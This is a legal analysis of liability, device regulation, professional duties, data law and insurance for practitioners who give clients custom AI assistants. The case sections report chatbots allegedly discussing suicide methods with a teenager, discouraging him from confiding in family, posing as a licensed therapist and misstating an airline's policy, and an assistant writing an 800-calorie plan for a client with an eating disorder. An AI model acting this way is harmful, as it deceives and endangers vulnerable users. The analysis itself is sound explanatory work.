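In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure or prevent a disease. Federal law excludes software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, updated its guidance on such wellness products in January 2026. Under the guidance, healthy eating is a wellness purpose, but a claim to treat an eating disorder such as anorexia is medical.

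A separate exclusion covers some software that makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can review the reasons for those recommendations themselves. Software that advises patients doesn't qualify. The eye-trauma GPT that OpenAI kept out of its store might therefore have been outside device law when only ophthalmologists used it, but not in its original mode for patients and parents.

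Intent depends mostly on what the maker claims. The dietitian's planner is a wellness product as long as she offers it for everyday meals. One client's hidden eating disorder doesn't turn it into a device, because the dietitian never intended it to treat that illness. This is fair to her, but it means device law doesn't protect the client.

An AI assistant that a therapist uses to treat depression counts as a medical device. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that purpose. FDA rules exempt licensed practitioners from registering as manufacturers if they make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear whether this exemption covers an AI assistant that patients use at home, so a therapist would be unwise to rely on it.

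The EU's Medical Device Regulation similarly treats software as a device if it has a medical purpose, but not if it is for lifestyle and well-being. Software that informs treatment decisions usually belongs at least to class IIa, for which the manufacturer needs approval from an independent body. The manufacturer is whoever markets the software under their own name. If a therapist in Germany gives a general OpenAI chatbot a treatment purpose that the company disclaims, she is the most likely to count as the manufacturer.

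The need for independent approval would also make the assistant high-risk under the AI Act from August 2028. Until then, medical device law is a much bigger obstacle for her than the AI Act, because it already applies. Few solo therapists could afford the approval, so most would have to buy an approved product or restrict the assistant to general information about topics like sleep and stress.

### Enforcement has focused on companies

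The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took action in 2024 against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The same reasoning would apply to a coach who tried ten questions on an assistant and then advertised that it was "as good as a therapist".

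In August 2025, Texas's attorney general began investigating whether Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Both services let users create their own characters, so the state was investigating the platforms over bots that users may have configured. A month later, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they protect children who use companion chatbots. The order did not accuse them of breaking the law.

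None of these actions was against an individual practitioner. A regulator with limited staff can protect more people by changing a platform's behaviour than by pursuing a practitioner with 60 clients. But a state licensing department needs only one complaint to start investigating a solo practitioner, and in Illinois the department can investigate any suspected violation.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

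In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump tried to limit state regulation by executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft legislation that would override many of those laws but spare those on child safety.

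An executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress would have to pass a law overriding it, or a court would have to strike it down. A therapist in Illinois who relied on the order alone would still risk the $10,000 penalty. Rules about who may practise a profession would be harder to displace than rules about how labs build models, because states have long controlled professional licensing.

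### The rules applied

The table assumes adult clients and an assistant that replies without human review. "Therapist" means a licensed psychotherapist whose assistant supports clients between sessions.

| Place | Dietitian's meal planner | Therapist's assistant | Lab and platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy law probably doesn't apply unless she offers help with an eating disorder | Illegal if it discusses clients' mental health with them; scheduling and reviewed drafts are allowed | May not offer AI therapy to the public; a general chatbot is probably allowed |
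| Germany | Clients must know it is AI; not high-risk while it covers healthy eating | Probably a medical device already if meant for treatment, and high-risk from August 2028 | Duties for general-purpose models and AI disclosure apply now; a duty to help new high-risk providers comes later, with an opt-out |
| California | May not imply that the AI is a dietitian | No ban like Illinois's; may not imply that the AI is licensed; companion rules may apply | Companion rules may apply; may not imply that the AI has a health licence |
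| Anywhere in the US | Not a medical device if it only encourages healthy eating | A medical device if meant to treat a disorder | FTC and state attorneys general can act on misleading claims |

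## What professional codes, confidentiality and insurance require

A practitioner's licence imposes duties to her clients that she cannot pass to a supplier. OpenAI's terms divide responsibility between her and OpenAI, but her licensing board is not a party to them. The board can suspend her licence for a breach of professional duty, even if no client has sued her or been harmed.

Regulators in Arizona, Minnesota, Missouri, New Mexico, Ontario and Québec all held that psychologists remain accountable when they use AI. The Association of State and Provincial Psychology Boards collected their views in *AI in Psychology Regulation Across Six U.S. and Canadian Boards*. Tony DeBono, who heads Ontario's regulator, said that psychologists "cannot defer responsibility to the technology". The Australian Psychological Society also holds psychologists fully responsible for any output that technology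 generates.

*The Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology* (2026) states that psychologists who develop, deploy or rely on AI share accountability with others. Sharing accountability seems fairer to a practitioner who didn't train the model, but a professional board can't discipline an AI lab, so it can act only on the practitioner's share.

### Guidance on tools that talk to clients

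Most professional guidance assumes that the professional reads the AI's output and then decides what to do with it. The British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy's (BACP) *Ethical Framework for the Counselling Professions 2026* took effect on 1 November. It requires members to assess the risk of an AI tool before using it, show that they are competent to use it, and understand how it handles data. They must also be able to show that they "have not deferred or outsourced [their] decision-making to AI tools".

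In BACP's *Ethics and the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a video about the new rule, an adviser compared the counsellor to "an ethical gate" through which the AI's output has to pass. A counsellor can check a draft letter before sending it, but isn't there to check an assistant's reply to a client at midnight.

Investigators may start from the same assumption. ASPPB's *AI in Psychological Practice* reported a keynote by the psychologist Ernest Wayde on what boards should ask when a complaint involves AI. One of the main questions was whether the practitioner had reviewed and critically evaluated the output. With live chat she almost never has, so her defence would depend on what she did before and after the conversation.

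The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) is more useful here because it covers tools that patients use themselves, with or without a clinician's oversight. The association accepts that such tools may suit some patients as "a supportive adjunct, not substitute" to ongoing therapy. If a clinician and patient agree to use one, the clinician should regularly review the guidance it gives.

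Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, which they wrote for a division of the association and which is not the association's official policy. They saw a place for AI between sessions, for example to coach a patient through homework, but wanted a professional to prescribe and monitor it. A therapist who gives patients a custom GPT can't monitor it unless they show her their chats. *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence*, from the separate American Psychiatric Association, urges caution about recommending such tools at all and mentions Tessa's diet advice.

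The Florida Bar said in a January 2024 ethics opinion that lawyers who use a chatbot to take details from prospective clients must tell them they are talking to a program. It also warned against overly welcoming chatbots that might start giving legal advice, because a person could reasonably believe that they now had a lawyer. The American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion dealt mainly with lawyers' own use of AI.

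Dietitians seem to have less specific guidance. In the UK, the Health and Care Professions Council regulates both dietitians and psychologists. It lets them delegate work only to someone with the knowledge, skills and experience to do it safely, and requires them to keep supervising it. The council wrote that rule with human delegates in mind. The AEP, a body for educational psychologists, based its AI principles on the council's standards and calls AI "a support tool, not a decision-making tool" (AEP, 2026), but a meal planner that chooses what a client eats is arguably making decisions.

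### Competence and delegated work

Under the code of the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), a counsellor must be competent to use an AI assistant as well as to counsel, so recognising a good answer isn't enough. An AI lab may be wise to assume that a layperson wrote the system prompt, but the counsellor's profession won't accept being a layperson in AI as an excuse.

Québec's regulator lists six factors for judging a psychologist's responsibility:

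- her competence and training with the tool;
- the client's informed consent;
- the tool's validity and reliability;
- human verification of its output;
- her attention to its biases and limitations;
- the potential for harm.

A dietitian judged by the same list could show training and consent if she had arranged them. She would struggle to show validity, because nobody has told her how often the model fails clients with eating disorders. Nobody verified the 800-calorie plan either.

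In ASPPB's *Exploring the Balance Between Innovation, Responsibility, and Human Judgment*, the psychologist Gabriel Cline compared AI to a capable intern whose work the psychologist must review. Professional codes already have rules for interns. American psychologists must delegate only what an assistant can do competently, and then check that the assistant does it competently. The American Bar Association has a similar rule for lawyers. In 2012 it changed the rule's title from nonlawyer "assistants" to nonlawyer "assistance", which makes the rule easier to apply to software. But few supervisors would let an intern advise 60 clients alone, at any hour, without seeing their files.

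Reading a small random sample of conversations can easily miss the dangerous ones. Suppose the dietitian's product lets her read her clients' conversations, and her 60 clients have 240 in four weeks. She reads a random 5%, or 12. If one client has three dangerous conversations in that time, her chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For a 90% chance, she would have to read 54% of them, or about 129 conversations, which would take nearly six and a half hours at three minutes each. She would do better to read every conversation that mentions vomiting, fasting or a very low calorie target, although she would still miss some risky ones.

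Professional competence also includes choosing which clients get the assistant. Epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026) reported a survey in which 54% of psychologists were comfortable with some patients using chatbots and 93% had concerns about certain patients using them. Only 6.3% of those invited replied, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the answers suggest that a careful professional would decide client by client. The dietitian instead sent all 60 clients the same link.

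### Informed consent

The labs require little more than telling clients that they are talking to an AI, but professional consent has to cover more. BACP members must be honest about the benefits and risks of an AI tool and get informed consent before they put a client's personal data into it. Québec's regulator wants clients to know the type of tool, its purpose and limits, how long it keeps their data and who can see it. Minnesota psychologists who use an innovative method must explain that its benefits are uncertain. Cooper and colleagues add that patients need a real chance to decline.

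The dietitian could cover most of this in a few lines:

> This meal planner is an AI. I wrote its instructions, but I can't read your conversations, and it doesn't have your medical history. OpenAI stores what you type. If you have ever had an eating disorder, please talk to me before you use it. You don't have to use it to stay my client.

The fourth sentence might have changed the outcome in the running example by giving the client a reason to mention the illness, but it might also have failed, since people with eating disorders often hide them. Consent doesn't replace the other duties. A client can accept a minor risk, such as a dull meal plan, but the tool must still be suitable for them.

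### Crises, records and apologies

BACP members must know their legal obligations on suicide risk and safeguarding where they practise and where the client lives. The American Psychological Association describes chatbots' handling of crises as "limited and unpredictable". A therapist may have to call an emergency department or complete forms for an involuntary admission, which a chat assistant can't do.

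If a patient tells a custom GPT at 2 a.m. that they intend to die, the professional who built it won't know. If her own software stores the message, she could know, and a board might ask why she didn't look until Monday. That gives her an incentive to choose the product that lets her see less. But this choice would give her little protection, because a board could also ask why she gave an unmonitored tool to someone at risk. She should at least tell clients that nobody monitors the conversations overnight and give them a number to call.

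Record-keeping rules are also hard to apply to AI chats. BACP requires a member's records to include all communications and other information she holds about a client. This would probably include chats stored in her own system, but she does not hold those in the client's ChatGPT account. New Mexico's psychology board has no specific rule for AI, but one of its members said the board would look for documentation of the AI's role and the psychologist's independent review.

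BACP also expects members to explain fully and promptly what went wrong, and to apologise. If a custom GPT's advice harmed a client, the counsellor would have to ask the client for the transcript before she could explain what went wrong.

### Practitioners without a licence

A life coach or private tutor usually has no licensing board. According to the American Psychological Association, licensed providers are bound by a code of ethics, requirements for clinical training and usually continuing education, a duty to report potential harm, and a state board. A coach may accept some of these voluntarily, but a client who complains about the coach's AI assistant may find that nobody has the power to stop the coach from working.

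In the UK, "counsellor" is not a legally protected title, so a counsellor whom BACP expels can carry on practising. BACP's code, including its rule on AI, also binds coaches who are members. It is therefore more useful for a client to know whether anyone can investigate the practitioner, and what sanctions they can impose, than whether she is a counsellor or a coach.

Clients who see coaches may have the same needs as clients who see therapists. Someone with depression may choose a coach because the coach is cheaper or has no waiting list. If a therapist decides that her code rules out a between-session assistant and a coach offers one, the client with less protection gets the riskier tool. This is a stronger reason to extend some duties to coaches, starting with consent and a complaints process, than to relax them for therapists.

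### Disciplinary decisions

No published disciplinary decision seems to involve an assistant that a practitioner gave to clients. We can infer little from this about how often such assistants cause harm, because boards mostly act on complaints. Wayde also noted that boards often lack AI-specific standards for judging cases. That may change. The Vermont Legislature's *H.816* (2026), a bill on AI in mental health services, amends the list of unprofessional conduct for which the state can discipline licensees.

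The nearest cases do not involve a professional who gave clients a custom AI assistant. Alston & Bird's *When AI Crosses the Line* (2026) discusses an enforcement action in Pennsylvania over a chatbot that allegedly presented itself as a psychiatrist. In 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer, Zachariah Crabill, who had filed a motion with invented cases from ChatGPT and then blamed an intern. Courts notice invented cases because the other side and the judge read the filing, but nobody checks a client's private chat with an assistant in that way.

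### Health data in the United States

HIPAA applies to healthcare providers only if they send health information electronically for certain standard transactions, chiefly billing insurers. A dietitian whose clients all pay her directly by card may not be covered. If HIPAA applies, she needs a business associate agreement with companies that handle patient data for her.

The main labs offer these agreements for business products, with conditions and excluded features that change often:

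| Company | Agreement available | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare | Consumer plans, ChatGPT Business |
| Anthropic | API, Claude Enterprise | Personal and Team plans |
| Google | Workspace, including its Gemini app; Google Cloud | Personal Gemini accounts |

The dietitian can upload a handout about fibre anywhere because it contains no patient information. A file called "Maria's diabetes plan" does contain it, and on a consumer plan the dietitian has no agreement that would allow her to upload the file.

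It is less clear what happens when Maria types the same facts into her own ChatGPT account. In examples the US health department published for app developers in 2016, a developer isn't working for the doctor if a patient downloads its app on the doctor's recommendation, but is if the doctor hired it to provide the app to patients. A custom GPT falls between these two cases, because the dietitian built it but the client uses it under the client's own contract with OpenAI.

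Connecting the assistant to the dietitian's own records brings further restrictions. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which cover apps, connectors and the custom connections inside GPTs, prohibit apps from creating, receiving, storing or transmitting protected health information. If the dietitian set a safe calorie target for each client and kept the targets on a server for the assistant to look up, the 800-calorie plan would be less likely. But those targets are probably protected health information under HIPAA, so she can't make them available through an app in ChatGPT. She would need her own software, the API and a signed agreement.

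A life coach who isn't a healthcare provider probably holds no protected health information under US law, so the ban may not affect her. She would still need express consent for sensitive data where the law requires it. OpenAI's rule is therefore strictest for the practitioners who already have the most duties. Some state laws fill part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, protects health data that HIPAA doesn't cover, and it applies to small businesses too.

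### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, places most duties on the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf.

If clients chat through the practitioner's own app, built on OpenAI's API, the practitioner is the controller and OpenAI is her processor. She needs a written data processing agreement with OpenAI and must respond when clients ask for a copy of their data. If she uses a reseller, the reseller is normally her processor and OpenAI is the reseller's sub-processor.

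When the client uses a personal ChatGPT account, OpenAI is an independent data controller. The practitioner is certainly a controller for anything she uploads about clients, and she might also be a joint controller of the chats. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German education company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to its Facebook page, because it had set up the page and influenced what Facebook collected, even though it received only anonymous statistics. A dietitian who instructs a GPT to ask for people's weight has arguably done something similar. If a court agreed, clients could demand data from her that she has no way to retrieve.

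Under OpenAI's terms for apps connected to ChatGPT, neither party processes personal data on the other's behalf. The practitioner therefore can't treat OpenAI as her data processor, and she remains responsible for any personal data that reaches her server. OpenAI also allows her to store the requests ChatGPT sends to her server only as needed to answer them or comply with the law. A professional code that requires fuller records may not count as law for this purpose.

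The GDPR requires an extra justification for processing health data. A dietitian or therapist bound by professional secrecy can often rely on its exception for healthcare. An unlicensed coach generally has fewer requirements to meet, but she has no such duty of secrecy, so she will usually need the client's explicit consent.

### Professional indemnity insurance

Professional indemnity insurance, which US clinicians call malpractice insurance, pays to defend a claim and covers compensation up to a limit. BACP members must have appropriate cover for the services they provide, and UK law requires the same of registered health professionals such as dietitians. Slides from a BACP event advise members not to use AI in therapeutic contexts without training, insurance and informed client consent.

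Many policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover a harmful meal plan depends on whether the assistant's advice counts as the dietitian's professional service. She would say it does, because she wrote the instructions and gave the assistant to her own clients. An insurer might answer that it agreed to insure a dietitian's judgement and that she exercised none over this plan.

Some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. They apply to general liability policies, which cover accidents such as a client falling on the stairs, so they matter less for professional advice. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for professional liability and other policies, that removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. It is unclear how many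 insurers of therapists and dietitians have adopted a similar exclusion. Other insurers sell cover for AI errors, but mainly to companies.

Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake happened. If a practitioner's insurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal in January 2027, she may have no cover for a later claim about a plan that her AI assistant wrote in November 2026. Most policies let her report a known problem before renewal and keep the old cover for it, but she may not know that her custom GPT has caused one.

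She can also lose cover by not telling her insurer about the assistant. In the UK, a business must present its risks fairly when it buys insurance. If she carelessly leaves the assistant out, and the insurer would have charged more, it can reduce the payment in proportion. Suppose she paid £200 for a policy that would have cost £500 had she disclosed the assistant. The insurer can pay 200/500, or 40%, of a £100,000 claim, and she must pay the other £60,000 herself. If the insurer would have refused to insure her, it can cancel the policy, return the £200 and pay nothing.

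OpenAI requires indemnities, including one in its App Developer Terms, but professional insurance policies commonly exclude liabilities that the insured person took on only by contract. Even a policy that pays the injured client might therefore not cover the indemnity owed to OpenAI.

A sole trader and her business are legally the same person, so an uninsured claim can reach her savings and possibly her home. Even a claim she defeats may cost her tens of thousands of pounds in legal fees. The client also loses out if a court awards £100,000 against someone who has only £15,000 to pay it.

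Before she gives the assistant to anyone, the dietitian should ask her insurer in writing whether her policy covers advice that an AI gives clients without prior review, including advice that causes physical injury. She should also ask whether it covers clients who live abroad. If the policy doesn't cover the AI's advice and she can't buy other cover, offering the assistant in the UK would put her registration at risk even if every meal plan were safe.

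## Who can be sued when a client is harmed

A client harmed by an assistant could sue the practitioner, the company that runs the model and any reseller between them. No reported lawsuit seems to name an individual practitioner over a custom assistant she gave to clients. The cases so far are mostly against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, a platform for chatbots with fictional or professional personas. We therefore have to estimate the dietitian's legal position from ordinary negligence law and from suits against much larger defendants.

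The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence that practitioners are safe from liability. Custom GPTs are only three years old, insurers settle many claims privately, and a client may never connect a relapse with a meal planner.

| Claim | Likely defendant | What the client must prove | Hardest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | Practitioner | She fell below the standard of a competent professional, and this caused the injury | Causation |
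| Defective design | Lab, platform or reseller | The assistant is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the injury | That it is a product |
| Failure to warn | Lab, platform or reseller | A proper warning was missing and would have prevented the injury | That the client would have heeded it |
| Ordinary negligence | Lab, platform or reseller | The company owed the client a duty of care and carelessly caused the injury | Duty and foreseeability |
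| Misleading statements | Whoever made or published them | The client relied on a false statement and lost by it | Reliance |

### Negligence by the practitioner

The dietitian owes her clients reasonable care because they are her clients. It is less certain that she owes any to a cousin who received a forwarded link.

To show that the dietitian was careless, the client would normally need another dietitian to testify about what a competent one would have done. English courts ask whether a responsible body of professionals would have accepted her conduct, and whether their view is logical. Few practitioners have offered assistants, so there is hardly any accepted practice to compare hers with, and an expert would probably reason from the rules on delegation and screening. A therapist in Illinois is easier to sue because the state bans AI from therapeutic communication with clients, and courts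 there treat the breach of a safety statute as initial evidence of negligence.

Causation is harder to prove. In most courts, the client must show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the client argues that the dietitian should have asked about eating disorders, but the court thinks there is a 40% chance that the client would have answered truthfully, the argument fails.

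The client could argue instead that the professional should have set a minimum calorie target in the system prompt. Suppose the model would have followed that instruction 95% of the time, and there is a 60% chance that the client would not then have got a similar plan from ordinary ChatGPT. Multiplying the two gives a 57% chance that the instruction would have prevented the harm, which is above the 50% needed to show causation. The figures are invented, but they show why a lawyer might focus more on the missing instruction than on the missing question.

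A court could also reduce the compensation if it considers the client's silence about the illness careless. But a careless defendant usually has to pay for the full injury even when the victim was unusually fragile. The hidden illness therefore helps the dietitian mainly in arguing that she was not careless.

Clients of other practitioners face different obstacles when they sue. A lawyer's client generally has to prove that the underlying case would have gone better with sound advice. A therapist's patient, or the patient's family, may have to overcome an old rule that treats suicide as the person's own act, though courts make exceptions for some treatment relationships. American courts have mostly refused to hear claims that bad teaching left a pupil uneducated, so a tutor is unlikely to be held liable for an assistant that explains algebra badly. The tutor would have much less protection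 if the assistant responded dangerously to a pupil who mentioned self-harm.

### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known case against a business that deployed a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the reduced fare after buying a ticket. Its reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

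The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal said it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or a fixed page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

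The dietitian could expect the same answer if she blamed the assistant. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Otherwise the case is a limited guide. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also knew its own refund policy and could easily have checked the chatbot's answer against it, while the right number of calories depends on the client. And the airline gave no evidence that it had taken care over the chatbot's accuracy, whereas a dietitian who kept the results of testing her assistant could offer them as evidence.

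### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, including one presented as a "licensed CBT therapist". In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, proceed.

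Character.AI resembles the GPT Store in that users can make their own characters, by entering a name, a description and a definition, and share them with others. Garcia alleged that these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. She sued the company, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, but did not sue anyone who had made a character.

The defendants argued that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness. Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from the ideas or expressions in it. Garcia had complained about the content of the conversations, but also about the lack of age checks and ways to report a problem, and about characters programmed with human mannerisms.

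A lawyer for the dietitian's client would therefore argue that the app writes severely restrictive diets without first checking the person's history, and that it never prompts builders of diet assistants to decide how to handle such diets. The lawyer would avoid arguing that the 800-calorie plan itself was bad advice. A court might still find this distinction artificial, since the plan is what hurt the client.

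The judge rejected the negligence argument that the company had a special duty to Setzer because it controlled the app, but the company could still owe a duty to reduce a foreseeable risk that it had created and could control. The Florida court also noted that a failure-to-warn claim does not succeed if the person did not read the warning or already knew the risk. OpenAI might argue that someone who had been treated for anorexia already knew the risk, although knowing that restricting food is dangerous is different from knowing that the assistant will recommend it.

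The defendants also claimed First Amendment protection. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If a higher court decides that it is speech, claims about what an assistant wrote will become much harder to win.

These rulings establish less than they seem to, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so neither a jury nor an appeal court has tested the reasoning in that case.

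### Is a foundation model a component?

Google had not released the Character.AI app, so Garcia needed another way to hold Google liable, such as the component-supplier rule. Under this rule, a component's maker is usually not liable for harm caused by the finished product. It is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the component and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

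A company that sells standard electric motors is normally not responsible for the injuries if a customer puts one in a meat grinder without a guard. It is responsible if the motor catches fire, and it may be responsible if its engineers helped design the grinder and left out the guard.

The judge accepted that Google could be a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without its computing services. It would not have been enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with another case, in which a court decided that a car-seat maker had not substantially participated in integrating its seats by designing them with the carmaker.

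Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reported that Google denied having made the app "or any component part of it". But Google's relationship with Character.AI was unusually close. It had employed the founders before they started the company, and later rehired them in a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

The rule hardly helps OpenAI in the case of a custom GPT, because ChatGPT is a finished product that OpenAI designs, runs and sells under its own name, and the dietitian adds a page of instructions and some handouts. The rule fits better when she or a reseller builds an app on the API, because OpenAI then supplies a general model to many businesses and may know little about what each one makes.

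The client could then argue that the model itself is defective, because it writes the same plan even without custom instructions. When Rodriguez and colleagues retested the requests that custom GPTs had failed, the bare model failed most of them too. OpenAI would reply that a very low-calorie plan is appropriate for some supervised patients, and that a general-purpose part does not become defective when one buyer forgets a safeguard. Both arguments are reasonable. The answer probably depends on whether making the model ask a question first would have been an easy and effective change.

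California's Supreme Court has also limited the rule in a way that could matter here. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from materials that suppliers had sold to his employer. The rule did not protect the suppliers, because the materials themselves, not the finished castings, had injured him directly while his employer used them as intended. A client can make a similar argument about a model, since it generates the words that cause the harm. That doesn't seem to me to stretch the principle, but no court appears to have applied it to AI.

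Alternatively, the client could show that OpenAI took a substantial part in integrating the model. Standard documentation and automatic checks, which every customer gets, are probably not enough. A lab whose engineers help a hospital chain design its assistant comes much closer to meeting that test. A solo dietitian's client may have a weaker claim against the lab than the hospital's patient, because nobody at the lab ever spoke to the dietitian.

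Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. The judge let the claim proceed partly because Google had tailored its services to Character.AI's needs. Ordinary API access is open to almost anyone, so such a claim would rarely succeed against a lab that supplies a small practice.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the California cases

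Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, partly by using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

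In February 2026 a judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. By December there were 33 suits, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, as The San Francisco Focal reported in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

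OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and the families argue that its design choices are product defects. This dispute was still unresolved at the start of December. If OpenAI wins on this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to show what OpenAI did carelessly.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical of the complaints. It pleads defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence, along with unfair competition and negligent undertaking. Negligent undertaking means carelessly performing a task that one took on to protect another person. The complaint names OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

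Two cases about health advice are closer to the dietitian's. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT for delayed care before a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication and that this was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court accepts that argument against a general chatbot, a practitioner's licence might make her assistant look more legitimate, but it would also give the client someone to hold to a professional standard.

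Calling ChatGPT a service can expose OpenAI to legal claims too. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI over a person's use of ChatGPT in a lawsuit without a lawyer. *Built to Blame*, by Epstein Becker Green, explains that the suit treats OpenAI as a service provider with professional liability, which is close to the duty the dietitian already has.

OpenAI also argues that it could not have foreseen particular harms. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, it argued that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It is easier to foresee that a restrictive meal plan could harm someone with an eating disorder, especially for a company whose usage policies mention disordered eating.

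Eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits on 14 October 2026, accusing OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims. The harms they describe include dangerous medical advice (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. These suits may force OpenAI to change ChatGPT, but they will not necessarily compensate individual clients.

Even if OpenAI wins, the cases could help later claimants. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that a defendant may have to disclose design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before a court rules in its favour. If those records become public, they could show how often a model fails people with eating disorders.

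### What the contracts change

The "solely responsible" clause in OpenAI's terms does not bind the client, so a court can hold OpenAI liable. OpenAI can then try to recover its losses from the dietitian.

The client's own agreement with OpenAI is a more serious obstacle. It caps OpenAI's liability and has the client accept the risk of using the output. American courts generally do not let the seller of a defective product use such terms to escape strict liability to an injured consumer, but they do enforce some waivers of liability for negligence. This gives OpenAI another reason to argue that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. In the UK, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

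OpenAI's US terms have also included an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. If it applied, the client might have to arbitrate against OpenAI while suing the dietitian in court over the same meal plan. The arbitrator and the court could then disagree about whether the model or the prompt was to blame.

Terms are a weaker defence against people who never accepted them, and minors can often withdraw from contracts. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a state case centres on her death and a federal case on his, and that the federal judge refused to halt the case over his death. Soelberg's use of ChatGPT would not normally make his mother a party to its terms. The same reasoning would help a client's child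 who ate from the 800-calorie plan.

#### Why a lawyer might sue both

In some states, suing OpenAI but not the dietitian can reduce what a client recovers, even though OpenAI has far more money. Florida juries can assign part of the fault to someone who is not in the case, and each defendant generally pays only its own share. Suppose a jury values the injury at $200,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 30% to the absent dietitian and 20% to the client. The client collects $100,000 from OpenAI and nothing for the dietitian's $60,000 share.

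In other states, one defendant may have to pay all or part of another's share. The client's lawyer would still have reason to sue the dietitian, because she may have insurance and her records could show who wrote what.

### Does immunity for hosted content protect a store?

Section 230, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It is the main reason people can rarely sue a social network over another user's post. The protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop.

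For the GPT Store, whether Section 230 protects OpenAI may depend on which text the client complains about. The dietitian wrote the name and description in the listing, so Section 230 probably protects OpenAI if a client complains only that the listing was misleading. But OpenAI trained and runs the model that wrote the meal plan, which makes it hard to argue that the plan came entirely from somebody else. In a nonbinding remark at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the immunity for this reason.

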